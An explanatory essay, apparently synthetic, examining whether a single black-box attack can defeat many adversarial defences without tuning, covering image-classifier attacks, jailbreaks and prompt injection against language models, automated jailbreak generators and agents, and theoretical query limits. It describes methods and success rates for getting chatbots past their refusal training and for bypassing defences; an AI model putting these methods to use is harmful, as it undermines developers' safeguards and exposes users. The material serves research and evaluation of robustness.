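# Can one black-box attack algorithm defeat many different defences without being tuned to each?

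## Attacks, defences and what the attacker can see

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a search for inputs that make the model fail, such as a photograph that a classifier mislabels although any person would label it correctly, or a message that gets a chatbot to write something its developer trained it to refuse. A defence is any change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to make such searches fail. Testing a defence properly usually requires studying how it works and building an attack for it, which is slow and depends a good deal on who does it. NATTACK (2019) reports using a single algorithm, which needs only a model's outputs, in place of such custom attacks against 13 defended image classifiers. Judging a claim like that requires knowing what the attacker could change and see, which researchers first defined precisely for image classifiers.

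### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that adding a hardly perceptible pattern to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They found the pattern by maximising the network's prediction error. The same pattern could also fool a different network trained on a different subset of the data, and later attacks relied heavily on this.

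An adversarial example is the altered image. The definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give comes to this. Take an image $x$ that the classifier correctly puts in class $y$, and write $g_k$ for the score the classifier gives to class $k$. Then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

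The middle condition limits the size of the change. With $p=\infty$ the norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, and with $p=2$ it is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The last condition requires the result to still be an image, with each of its $d$ colour values between 0 and 1.

Computers normally store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why the bound 8/255 appears throughout this literature. It lets the attacker move every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps in either direction, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small images in ten classes) and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Its L2 bound for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three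 colours each, or 3,072 values. An attacker who spreads an L2 change of 0.5 evenly moves each value by only about 2.3 steps, while one who changes a single value can move it by 127.

The bound exists so that the correct label stays the same. Without it the problem is trivial, because an attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. The 8/255 bound is a convention, however, and does not guarantee that the changes are invisible. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the images that a standard attack suite produces at this bound. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly. They still defend using them because the bounds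 are exact and a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under looser and more realistic rules.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard way to find an adversarial example, for somebody who has the model's weights, is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ does badly on image $x$ with label $y$. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard for the L-infinity norm, each step is

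$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. The attack moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. The attack usually starts from a random point and repeats these steps.

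PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted change, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were all about equally high. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up less well in practice than their experiments suggested. Croce and Hein traced some overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size and to the loss function most people use with it.

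Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training picks weights that make the average loss small, while adversarial training picks weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of training images and trains the network on the results. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch at a bound of 8/255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training, and 45.8% when they attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. Despite these weaknesses, this defence has held up best against other people's attacks.

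### What the attacker can see

PGD requires the model's weights. An attacker outside a commercial service has much less than that, and which attacks are possible depends heavily on how much access they have.

- With weights and gradients (white-box access) the attacker can compute anything the model's owner can.
- With full scores, the attacker submits an image and gets back a probability for every class. By nudging the image and seeing how the scores move, the attacker can estimate the gradient without ever computing it.
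- With the label only, a small nudge usually changes nothing. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, got round this by starting from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and walking at random towards the original while keeping the label wrong.
- With no queries at all, the attacker has to prepare the image elsewhere and send it once.

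Many commercial services are an intermediate case, returning scores for only the few most likely classes. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, found only one attack designed for that situation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, adds "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. People use all these names loosely, especially "black-box", which covers both an attacker with unlimited queries and full scores and one who gets a single blind attempt.

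Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. By that rule, the decisive test gives the attacker white-box access, because a model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

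There are two basic kinds of black-box attack. A query attack sends altered versions of an image to the target and uses the answers to improve the next version. A transfer attack relies on the effect that Szegedy and colleagues noticed. The attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model, with white-box access, and hopes that they fool the target too. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) combined the two. They sent synthetic images to a classifier hosted by MetaMind, trained a substitute on the labels that came back, and attacked the substitute. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%.

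Transfer attacks are less effective against defended models. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on an independently trained copy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, then tested the resulting images on the original. Accuracy fell from 87.3% on unmodified images to 64.2%, compared with 45.8% under the white-box attack. When the substitute had ordinary training instead, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. A transfer attack depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, so its failure is weak evidence that the target is robust. A query attack avoids this dependence because it is guided by the defended model's own outputs.

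### When the gradient is useless

White-box access helps a PGD attacker only if the gradient points in a useful direction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defenders had claimed that all nine were robust against white-box attackers, but had not proved it mathematically for any of them. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient absent, random or numerically useless. PGD failed against these defences, but adversarial examples still existed and other methods could find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences were adversarial training and a variant of it, and the attacks could not push their accuracy below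 what the defenders had claimed.

Their repair for absent gradients has the name Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence first passes the image through some cleaning step $g$, such as JPEG compression, and then classifies the result with an ordinary network $f$. The cleaning step has no usable derivative, so the gradient of $f(g(x))$ is unavailable. But the defender designed $g$ to leave images looking much the same, $g(x)\approx x$, and the derivative of a function that changes nothing is simply 1. So the attacker runs the real $g$ on the way forward and pretends on the way back that it was not there:

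$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

Where $g$ changes the image more drastically, the attacker replaces it with a similar smooth function, again only for the backward pass. This makes each step slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps.

Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels). This encoding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its designers measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0% at the same perturbation bound. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, the claimed accuracy was 80%, but it fell to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

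The designers' own results had contained a warning. Images transferred from another model cut the accuracy of the combined defence to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under the white-box attack. A good white-box attack would have done at least as well as the transferred images, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones among the symptoms of obfuscated gradients. Whenever a black-box attack appears to match or beat a white-box one, the white-box attack may just have been a poor one.

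For random gradients the repair is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a randomly chosen transformation $t$ to each image before classifying it, the gradient for any one draw is mostly noise. The attacker instead goes after the average over draws, using the identity

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

and estimates the right-hand side by computing the gradient for a number of draws and taking the mean. One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded every image, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. EOT took its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

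All of this took a person who understood each defence. Cropping and rescaling called for EOT and JPEG compression for BPDA. A defence that rebuilt the image from patches of clean ones needed both together. Hence the appeal of attacks that never differentiate anything. In the same year Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tried an old optimisation method called SPSA. It picks a random direction $v$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, evaluates the attacker's objective $J$ a small distance $\eta$ away on either side, and takes

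$$\frac{J(x+\eta v)-J(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}\,v$$

as a rough gradient, averaged over many such directions. Because $\eta$ is a real distance and not an infinitesimal one, the estimate can pick up the overall slope of a staircase whose every step is flat. It doesn't matter to the method what sits between input and output. With gradient-free search Uesato and colleagues brought several published defences close to zero. PixelDefend, which uses a second network to clean up each image and was also among the seven with obfuscated gradients, went from 75% accuracy to under 10%. For the adversarially trained network the reported figure moved only from 47% to "<47%".

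The approach needs many queries. Estimating the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image one colour value at a time, with two evaluations each, takes 6,144 queries per step, so methods like SPSA use random directions instead. Defenders can also interfere with the estimate. Brendel and colleagues point out that randomness inside the model swamps small differences in score, and that some training methods make the score flat around each image, so that neither finite steps nor true gradients reveal the slope. Croce and colleagues kept defences with zero gradients off their leaderboard partly because they judged that gradient-free attacks perform worse than gradient-based ones.

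### Two ways of counting success

Papers on defences mostly report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under *every* permitted change, but checking this exactly is infeasible for all but small networks. Researchers instead measure accuracy under a particular attack. A better attack might find more failures, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

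Papers on attacks tend to report the attack success rate, the share of attempted cases in which the attack reached its goal. If the attacker attempts only the images that the model gets right to begin with, and any wrong label counts as success, the two are related by

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}} .$$

Of 1,000 test images, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 873 correctly before the attack and 458 after, so the attack succeeded on 415 of 873, or 47.5%. The transfer attack left 642 correct, a success rate of 26.5%. Counting the 127 images that were misclassified from the start would raise the first figure to 54.2%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be correctly classified, so a success rate is hard to compare with others without its denominator.

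The conversion also fails for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label. An image that gets a different wrong label lowers robust accuracy but counts as a failed attack.

### The same problem with language models

The two main kinds of attack on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer meant it to withhold. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its own user, for instance by leaking private data or deleting files. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of access that closely follow those for images: the attacker has the weights, sees the scores the model gives to possible outputs,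 or sees only the text that the model generates.

Less carries over from images to language models than this suggests. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, since the attacker may write anything, so threat models mostly limit access and the number of attempts. Gradients are also less useful, because text is discrete and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. A well-run gradient attack is therefore a doubtful benchmark for black-box attacks on language models, though it is the natural one for images.

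Successes are also harder to count for chatbots than for image classifiers. An image has a correct label, but a chatbot answers in free text, and someone has to decide whether the answer actually contains the harmful content the attacker asked for. Some tests of prompt injection avoid this problem by checking only whether the model printed a fixed phrase. For jailbreaks, researchers usually have another language model, the judge, score each response. The attack success rate is then the share of requests that the judge scores as successful. Judges make mistakes that an automated attack can learn to exploit, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

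## What "universal" and "without tuning" mean

*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes its attack as universal and stresses that it was not tailored to each defence. Checking these claims requires a definition of both terms, because researchers use "universal" for at least four different properties and disagree about how much a person may adjust an attack before it counts as tailored.

### Four things called universal

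The word can describe a single pattern that fools a classifier on many images, an idea that Li and colleagues credit to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017). An ordinary attack computes a new change $\delta$ for each image. Here the attacker wants one change $\epsilon$ for all of them. Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, define it as the smallest $\epsilon$ for which

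$$\mathbb{P}_{x\in\mathcal{N}}\big(f(x+\epsilon)\neq f(x)\big)\ge p,$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of natural images, $f$ is the classifier and $p$ is the share of images the attacker wants to fool. They found such patterns for a small CIFAR-10 network while seeing only its labels. The probability runs over images, and $f$ stays the same throughout. Whether the patterns would also work on other networks they left to future work, so their result tells us nothing about a second classifier, defended or not.

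For language models, a universal attack is often a suffix, a string that the attacker appends to any request. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that suffixes optimised on one model and one harmful request also worked for other requests and other models. The paper's improved version succeeded on 90% of attempts against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 76% against GPT-4o. Against Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains the model to resist attacks, it succeeded on 25%, ten times the rate of a standard white-box attack.

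A jailbreak strategy can also be universal across forbidden topics, if the attacker writes it once and then inserts any request. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) wrote such a template and tried it on 50 harmful requests. According to the judge, it worked on all 50 against GPT-3.5 Turbo and on none against Llama-2-Chat. They reached 100% on Llama-2-Chat only by adding an automated search. They customised their attacks for each model but not for each request, and concluded that no single method works on every model.

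NATTACK claims that its algorithm is universal. For each image and each network, the algorithm learns a separate probability distribution over permitted changes, then samples from it until the network mislabels the image. Most of the images that fooled one defended network did not fool the others. An algorithm can therefore work across defences even when the images it produces do not. A pattern, suffix or template can also work across images, requests or topics and still fail against another defence.

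### One attack for all, or one for each

Write $S(A,D)$ for "attack $A$ defeats defence $D$", and $\mathcal{D}$ for some class of defences. Two claims are easy to confuse:

$$\exists A\;\forall D\in\mathcal{D}:\; S(A,D) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall D\in\mathcal{D}\;\exists A:\; S(A,D).$$

The left-hand claim is that one attack defeats every defence in the class. The right-hand claim is only that each defence has some attack that defeats it, possibly a different attack each time. The left-hand claim implies the right-hand one, but not vice versa.

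Each defence in a group may fall to some attack even if no single attack defeats them all. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and, using only known techniques, got every one well below its claimed accuracy. The designers of nearly all of these defences had already tested them with attacks meant for them. Tramèr and colleagues report that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, and they conclude that attacks of this kind "cannot be automated".

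The order of the quantifiers determines who moves first. If the claim is that every defence has some attack that defeats it, the attacker reads the defence before picking an attack. Athalye and colleagues point out how much this favours the attacker, who needs one method that works, while the defender has to show that none does. If the claim is that one attack defeats every defence, the attacker commits first. The next defender can read the published algorithm and build something to stop it, so past successes are weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues are careful to say only that their algorithm may generalise better to new defences.

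For a fixed list of defences there is a cheap way to get from the right-hand claim to the left-hand one, which is to run every attack in turn and keep whatever works. This is good practice when testing a defence. Athalye and colleagues recommend doing it image by image. Let $c(a,x)$ be 1 if the classifier is still right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ images,

$$\frac1N\sum_x \min_a c(a,x)\;\le\;\min_a \frac1N\sum_x c(a,x).$$

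Robust accuracy against a set of attacks can be scored in two ways. The first counts an image as lost if any attack broke it, and the second measures accuracy under the single best attack. Croce and Hein score AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks, in the first way. One CIFAR-10 model kept 31.19% accuracy under the most effective of the four and 29.35% under all of them together.

A big enough bundle of attacks will therefore beat any list of defences that somebody has already broken, but its query count is the sum of the queries used by each attack. It is not guaranteed to beat a defence that is not on the list. A claim of universality is meaningful only if a rule defines the class of defences (say, every defended CIFAR-10 classifier that returns scores) and the attacker fixes the query budget in advance.

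Each defence also has its own threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5. An attacker who fools it with an L-infinity change of less than 0.1 has learned something useful about the model but has not broken the defence, because the claim doesn't cover that kind of change.

### How badly a defence has to fail

$S(A,D)$ also needs a definition of "defeats", and papers use at least three.

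The weakest sense of "defeat" is that robust accuracy falls below what the designers claimed. A slightly better attack, or more patience, is usually enough to achieve this. Croce and Hein list one adversarially trained model whose designers had reported 56.30% and which kept 56.03% under AutoAttack. Another model in the same table fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Both count as defeated in this sense, but nobody would call the first defence broken.

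A stricter standard is that the defended model does no better than the same model without the defence. This comparison isolates what the defence contributes. Tramèr and colleagues report meeting this standard for most of the thirteen defences they tested, and say they were not trying to push accuracy to zero.

Total failure means the attack succeeds on essentially every input. For a defence wrapped around an ordinary image classifier, this is nearly the same as the previous standard, because an ordinary classifier already has a robust accuracy of about zero at 8/255. The two standards differ when the designers combine their defence with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues found that adding PixelDefend's image-cleaning step to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than adversarial training alone. The combination still classified many attacked images correctly,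 but that robustness came from the adversarial training.

With language models too, an attack can defeat a defence without succeeding on every request. Suppose an attack gets harmful answers to 60 out of 100 requests from a bare model, and to 58 after the developer adds a filter. The filter does almost nothing against that attack, even though the attack still fails on 42 requests. Without the figure for the bare model, a 58% success rate could suggest that the filter is partly effective.

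Papers also describe these outcomes inexactly. Athalye and colleagues count six defences as "completely" circumvented, including PixelDefend with an ordinarily trained classifier, which had a claimed accuracy of 46% and kept 9%. The defence they list as partly circumvented kept 55%. A count like "13 defences beaten" can therefore mix very different results. It is more informative to compare each defence with the undefended model under the same attack and the same bound.

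### What stays the same from one defence to the next

"One algorithm" and "without tuning" both describe what the attacker keeps fixed when moving to a new defence. Each row of this table shows one possibility and gives the attacker more freedom than the row above.

| What stays fixed | What may differ between defences |
|---|---|
| The attack input | Nothing |
| A trained attacker | The inputs it produces |
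| The algorithm and its settings | The inputs, and whatever the algorithm learns while running |
| The algorithm, with settings chosen again | Also step sizes, sample sizes and similar numbers |
| The procedure that designs attacks | Also the algorithm itself |

Universal success is easier to achieve further down the table, and it means less. In the bottom row, the difference between the two quantified claims nearly disappears. If every defence $D$ has some attack that defeats it, then a function $F$ assigns each defence a winning attack, so $S(F(D),D)$ holds for all $D$. Calling $F$ "one universal procedure" adds only that someone can carry it out with reasonable resources. Loosely speaking, a capable research team is such a procedure, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they attacked.

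Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, turned part of $F$ into a program. They noticed that attacks built for particular defences mostly reuse the same parts: a basic attack algorithm, a loss function, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. Their program, A³, searches over combinations of these parts. It first looks for a stand-in that is easier to attack than the defended network, by trying BPDA at each possible point and trying to delete layers. Then it picks a sequence of attacks, choosing each one for the images that the earlier ones failed to break. To save time, it tries candidates on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, and retests those on more images. A³ uses the stand-in only to find adversarial images, and counts them only if they also fool the real defended model.

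A³ was tested on 24 defences. Its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack or slightly stronger on 14 of them, and produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on the other 10. This is evidence that adapting an attack doesn't always take a person, but only for attacks that can be assembled from known parts. It is not evidence that a black-box attack can do the same, because A³ needs the model's full code.

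Tuning most naturally begins where the attacker chooses settings again for a new defence. There are two difficulties with drawing the line there.

An attacker who uses an attack's default settings is still relying on tuning that other people did earlier, against other defences. Carlini and colleagues observe that the designers of existing attacks adapted their settings to the defences that existed at the time, so the defaults may work badly on a new kind of defence. If the test includes the defences used for that tuning, the attack has an advantage that will not carry over to others. Settings chosen on one set of defences and tested on another would be much more convincing.

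The other is that a program can do the adjusting. AutoAttack's version of PGD starts with a large step and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. Croce and Hein call the attack parameter-free because they fixed this rule in advance for all models, but the step sizes it ends up using depend on the defence. A³ goes much further and replaces the loss function or the whole attack, again by a rule fixed in advance. Yao and colleagues describe the result as an attack tuned for the given defence, which seems right even though nobody tuned it by hand.

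A workable test for tuning by people is whether someone could run the whole attack from written instructions without knowing which defence they faced. A³ passes this test, so anyone claiming "no tuning" must also state what the program could change. A program that searches only over inputs runs the same attack each time, but one that searches over attacks does the tuning itself, and that search should count towards the budget.

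### Hard cases

Li and colleagues ran NATTACK with the same settings against every defence, then fine-tuned two of those settings for the inputs that had resisted. This would pass the test if they had specified in advance which settings to try after a failure, and in what order, because the attack would then be one algorithm with a larger budget. They describe no such schedule. Since the resistant inputs came from some defences and not others, this is a mild form of per-defence tuning. The adversarial images it produced are still valid, but the tuning weakens the claim that one configuration found them all.

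AutoAttack has a special mode for randomised defences, which averages over repeated passes through the model. A person has to switch it on, so they have to know that the defence is random. An attacker who receives scores could discover this by submitting the same image several times and comparing the results. An attack that ran this check itself would not need a person to choose the mode. Automating the choice makes little difference here, but it would matter more with each added mode that required a person to recognise the type of defence.

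*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) raises a different problem.

 

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* introduces IHO, an attack that trains one language model to write jailbreaks for another. The attacker model writes prompts, the target answers, a judge scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. An attacker can train the model once and use it unchanged on new targets, which puts it in the table's row for a trained attacker. This works less well when the new target is much more or much less robust than the old one. Alternatively, the attacker can train the model from scratch on each target. The weights then differ between defences, but the code and settings can stay the same, and training changes only which prompts the model writes. This is close to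 what NATTACK does when it learns a new distribution for each image. Retraining under fixed settings therefore counts as one algorithm without tuning, if the training queries count towards the query budget.

The hardest case is an AI agent that writes new attack code for each defence. *Claudini* (2026) distinguishes this from the more familiar approach, in which a language model writes the harmful prompt itself. In *Claudini*, the model writes the algorithm that searches for prompts. Yao and colleagues thought in 2021 that truly new attacks were out of reach for full automation, but *Claudini* reports that an agent discovered state-of-the-art ones. The agent and its instructions can stay the same for every defence, so a person who knows nothing about the defence could start the run. But the agent chooses losses, components and strategies to suit each defence, which is tuning. Success would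 therefore show that a machine can do the tuning, but not whether any single attack works without it.

### Knowing the defence and reacting to it

Much of the confusion about tuning comes from the word "adaptive". Athalye and colleagues use it for an attack that is designed after the defence is fully specified and uses knowledge of how it works. If the defender changes the defence, the attacker has to account for the new version. Tramèr and colleagues use the word in the same way, and complain that designers often reuse an "adaptive" attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how to change it for their own defence.

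IHO is adaptive in a different sense, which *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* calls "adapting". An adapting attack uses signals from the target to adjust itself, so a plainer name is "feedback-driven". Settling for this kind of attack is practical because designing one by hand for a single language-model defence takes a lot of work, and people have to repeat that work for every new target.

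Other papers use "adaptive" for both. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) applies it to attackers who optimise against the defence, and reports that six black-box attacks of this kind succeeded 2.92% of the time on average against one defended model. That is a good result against optimisation, but it does not show how the defence would fare against someone who had studied its design and planned around it. Nasr and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They define adaptive attackers as people who change their strategy to counter a defence's design, but they also describe a "general adaptive attack framework", a loop of repeated attempts and updates. In their experiments, they picked the type of attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence and then let it optimise.

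An attacker can adapt an attack to a defence without having the model's weights. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that browse the web, the adaptive attacker knows the defence's prompts and decision rules and may query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds, but has no weights or gradients. Conversely, someone who runs PGD with default settings on a defended classifier has all the weights but makes no use of how the defence works. Tramèr and colleagues recommend black-box attacks in some white-box evaluations, where the loss is hard to differentiate. Someone who chooses a black-box method for that reason is using their knowledge of the defence, so the attack as a whole is still adaptive.

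Someone who knows a defence's design can often tell why an attack fails, while a black-box attack has only the outputs to work from, which show that it failed and perhaps by how much. Suppose a detector replaces every harmful answer from a chatbot with the same refusal. An attack that learns from the chatbot's text gets the same reply to a hopeless attempt as to one that nearly worked, so it has little to learn from until an attempt gets through. A person who knows about the detector can plan for it from the start. However, feedback can lead an attack to weaknesses that nobody anticipated, including the defence's designers. The claim that one black-box algorithm beats every defence in a class without tuning means that, for that class, feedback within the query budget can replace knowledge of the design.

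## Whether such an attack is possible in principle

For one black-box algorithm to beat every defence in a class, three things have to be true of each of them:

- The defended model has adversarial inputs inside the permitted region.
- An attacker who submits one can tell that it worked.
- The model's replies to failed attempts guide the algorithm to such an input within the query budget.

An attacker can easily tell whether an input worked with images, but this is harder with chatbots, where the attacker relies on a judge. The serious doubts are about whether adversarial inputs exist at all, and whether anyone can find them with a practical amount of effort.

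### Search without a budget

An attacker with unlimited queries can find adversarial examples by exhaustive search. Colour values are whole numbers, so each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has at most 17 options within 8/255 of the original, and the attacker can submit every combination in turn. If the classifier is deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same image, this finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. The search needs only the label and works identically against every defence, so it is already a black-box attack that needs no tuning. However, it can take up to $17^{3072}$ queries, or about $10^{3780}$.

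*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale, measured by the number of queries. At the white-box end, the attacker knows the classifier's answer to every input. An attacker may have unlimited queries in practice, though they still have to pay for the computing time. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who runs the model on their own hardware while a secure enclave hides its weights.

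The claim therefore needs a limit on the number of queries. Let $S_q(A,D)$ mean "attack $A$ defeats defence $D$ within $q$ queries". The claim worth arguing about is that $\exists A\;\forall D\in\mathcal{D}: S_q(A,D)$ for some number of queries $q$ that a real attacker could make.

### When the replies reveal nothing

A classifier could return the correct label, with the same scores, everywhere in the permitted region except in a hidden fraction $p$ of it, where it returns a wrong label. Every reply would be identical until the attacker landed in the hidden part, so the attacker would learn from a failure only not to submit that image again.

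Random guessing then takes $1/p$ queries on average, and about $\ln(1/\eta)/p$ to succeed with probability $1-\eta$. If $p$ is one in a million, an attacker needs a million queries on average and about three million for a 95% chance of success. Three million queries take 50 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. If $p$ is one in $10^{30}$, the average search of $10^{30}$ queries would take about 32 trillion years at a billion queries a second. Even then, about $10^{3750}$ of the roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted images would fool the classifier.

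Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that a cleverer search does not help against models that misbehave only on rare trigger inputs. In the proof, a random hash function scatters the triggers over the input space, so each new query has the same chance $p$ of hitting one, however it is chosen. After $m$ queries, the chance of at least one hit is at most $mp$. If $p=10^{-30}$, a million queries succeed with probability at most $10^{-24}$.

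That bound is an average over all the places where the hidden region might be. For any algorithm fixed in advance, at least one placement must therefore hold its chance of success to $qp$ or less. When $qp$ is tiny, this means

$$\forall A\;\exists D\in\mathcal{D}:\;\neg S_q(A,D),$$

which is the exact negation of the universal claim for this class of classifiers. Each classifier in the class still has an attack that beats it in one query, which is to submit an image from its own hidden region.

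Real models usually reveal some information, but not everything. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a lower bound on the number of queries needed to attack a language model. The bound is inversely proportional to the information each reply reveals about what the attacker wants to know, and it also applies to attacks that adjust each query to earlier replies.

### No free lunch

A well-known theorem seems to settle the matter against any general-purpose search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of inputs and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any function $f$ that assigns a score to each input. An algorithm chooses the next input from the scores seen so far, and only distinct inputs count towards its cost. Let $d_m^y$ be the sequence of scores that an algorithm has seen after $m$ evaluations. Then for any two algorithms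 $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d_m^y\mid f,m,a_2).$$

All search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible functions. Random search does as well as hill climbing, and so does an algorithm that moves downhill when the goal is to find the highest point.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three images, each of which either fools the classifier or doesn't, so there are eight possible classifiers. If the attacker submits the first image and it fails, four classifiers remain possible. The second image fools two of them, and the third also fools two. No rule for choosing the next image can beat any other, because the first result gives no information about the other two images.

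The theorem depends on giving every function the same weight. Almost all of those functions are noise, in which two images that differ by one step in one pixel have unrelated scores, and nobody trains a classifier like that. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe the exact condition for a tie. If every function in a set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which input gets which score, for any function in the set, always produces another function in the set. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

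If the hidden region can be any $k$ of the $N$ permitted images, shuffling the images only moves the region, which produces another classifier of the same kind. Every algorithm that avoids repeats therefore needs the same average number of queries, $(N+1)/(k+1)$, or about $1/p$. Defended image classifiers lack this property, because shuffling a trained network's scores among all the permitted images gives a classifier that training would not produce.

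This removes the theorem as an objection to NATTACK, but it is not an argument in NATTACK's favour. Wolpert and Macready stress that structure in a class of problems does not justify a particular algorithm unless the algorithm matches that structure. Assuming that real problems are simple is not enough either. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) replaces the uniform average with one that favours functions a short program can generate. Some algorithms then do better than others, but no computable algorithm does much better than random search. Evidence for a universal attack therefore has to come from more specific properties of trained networks.

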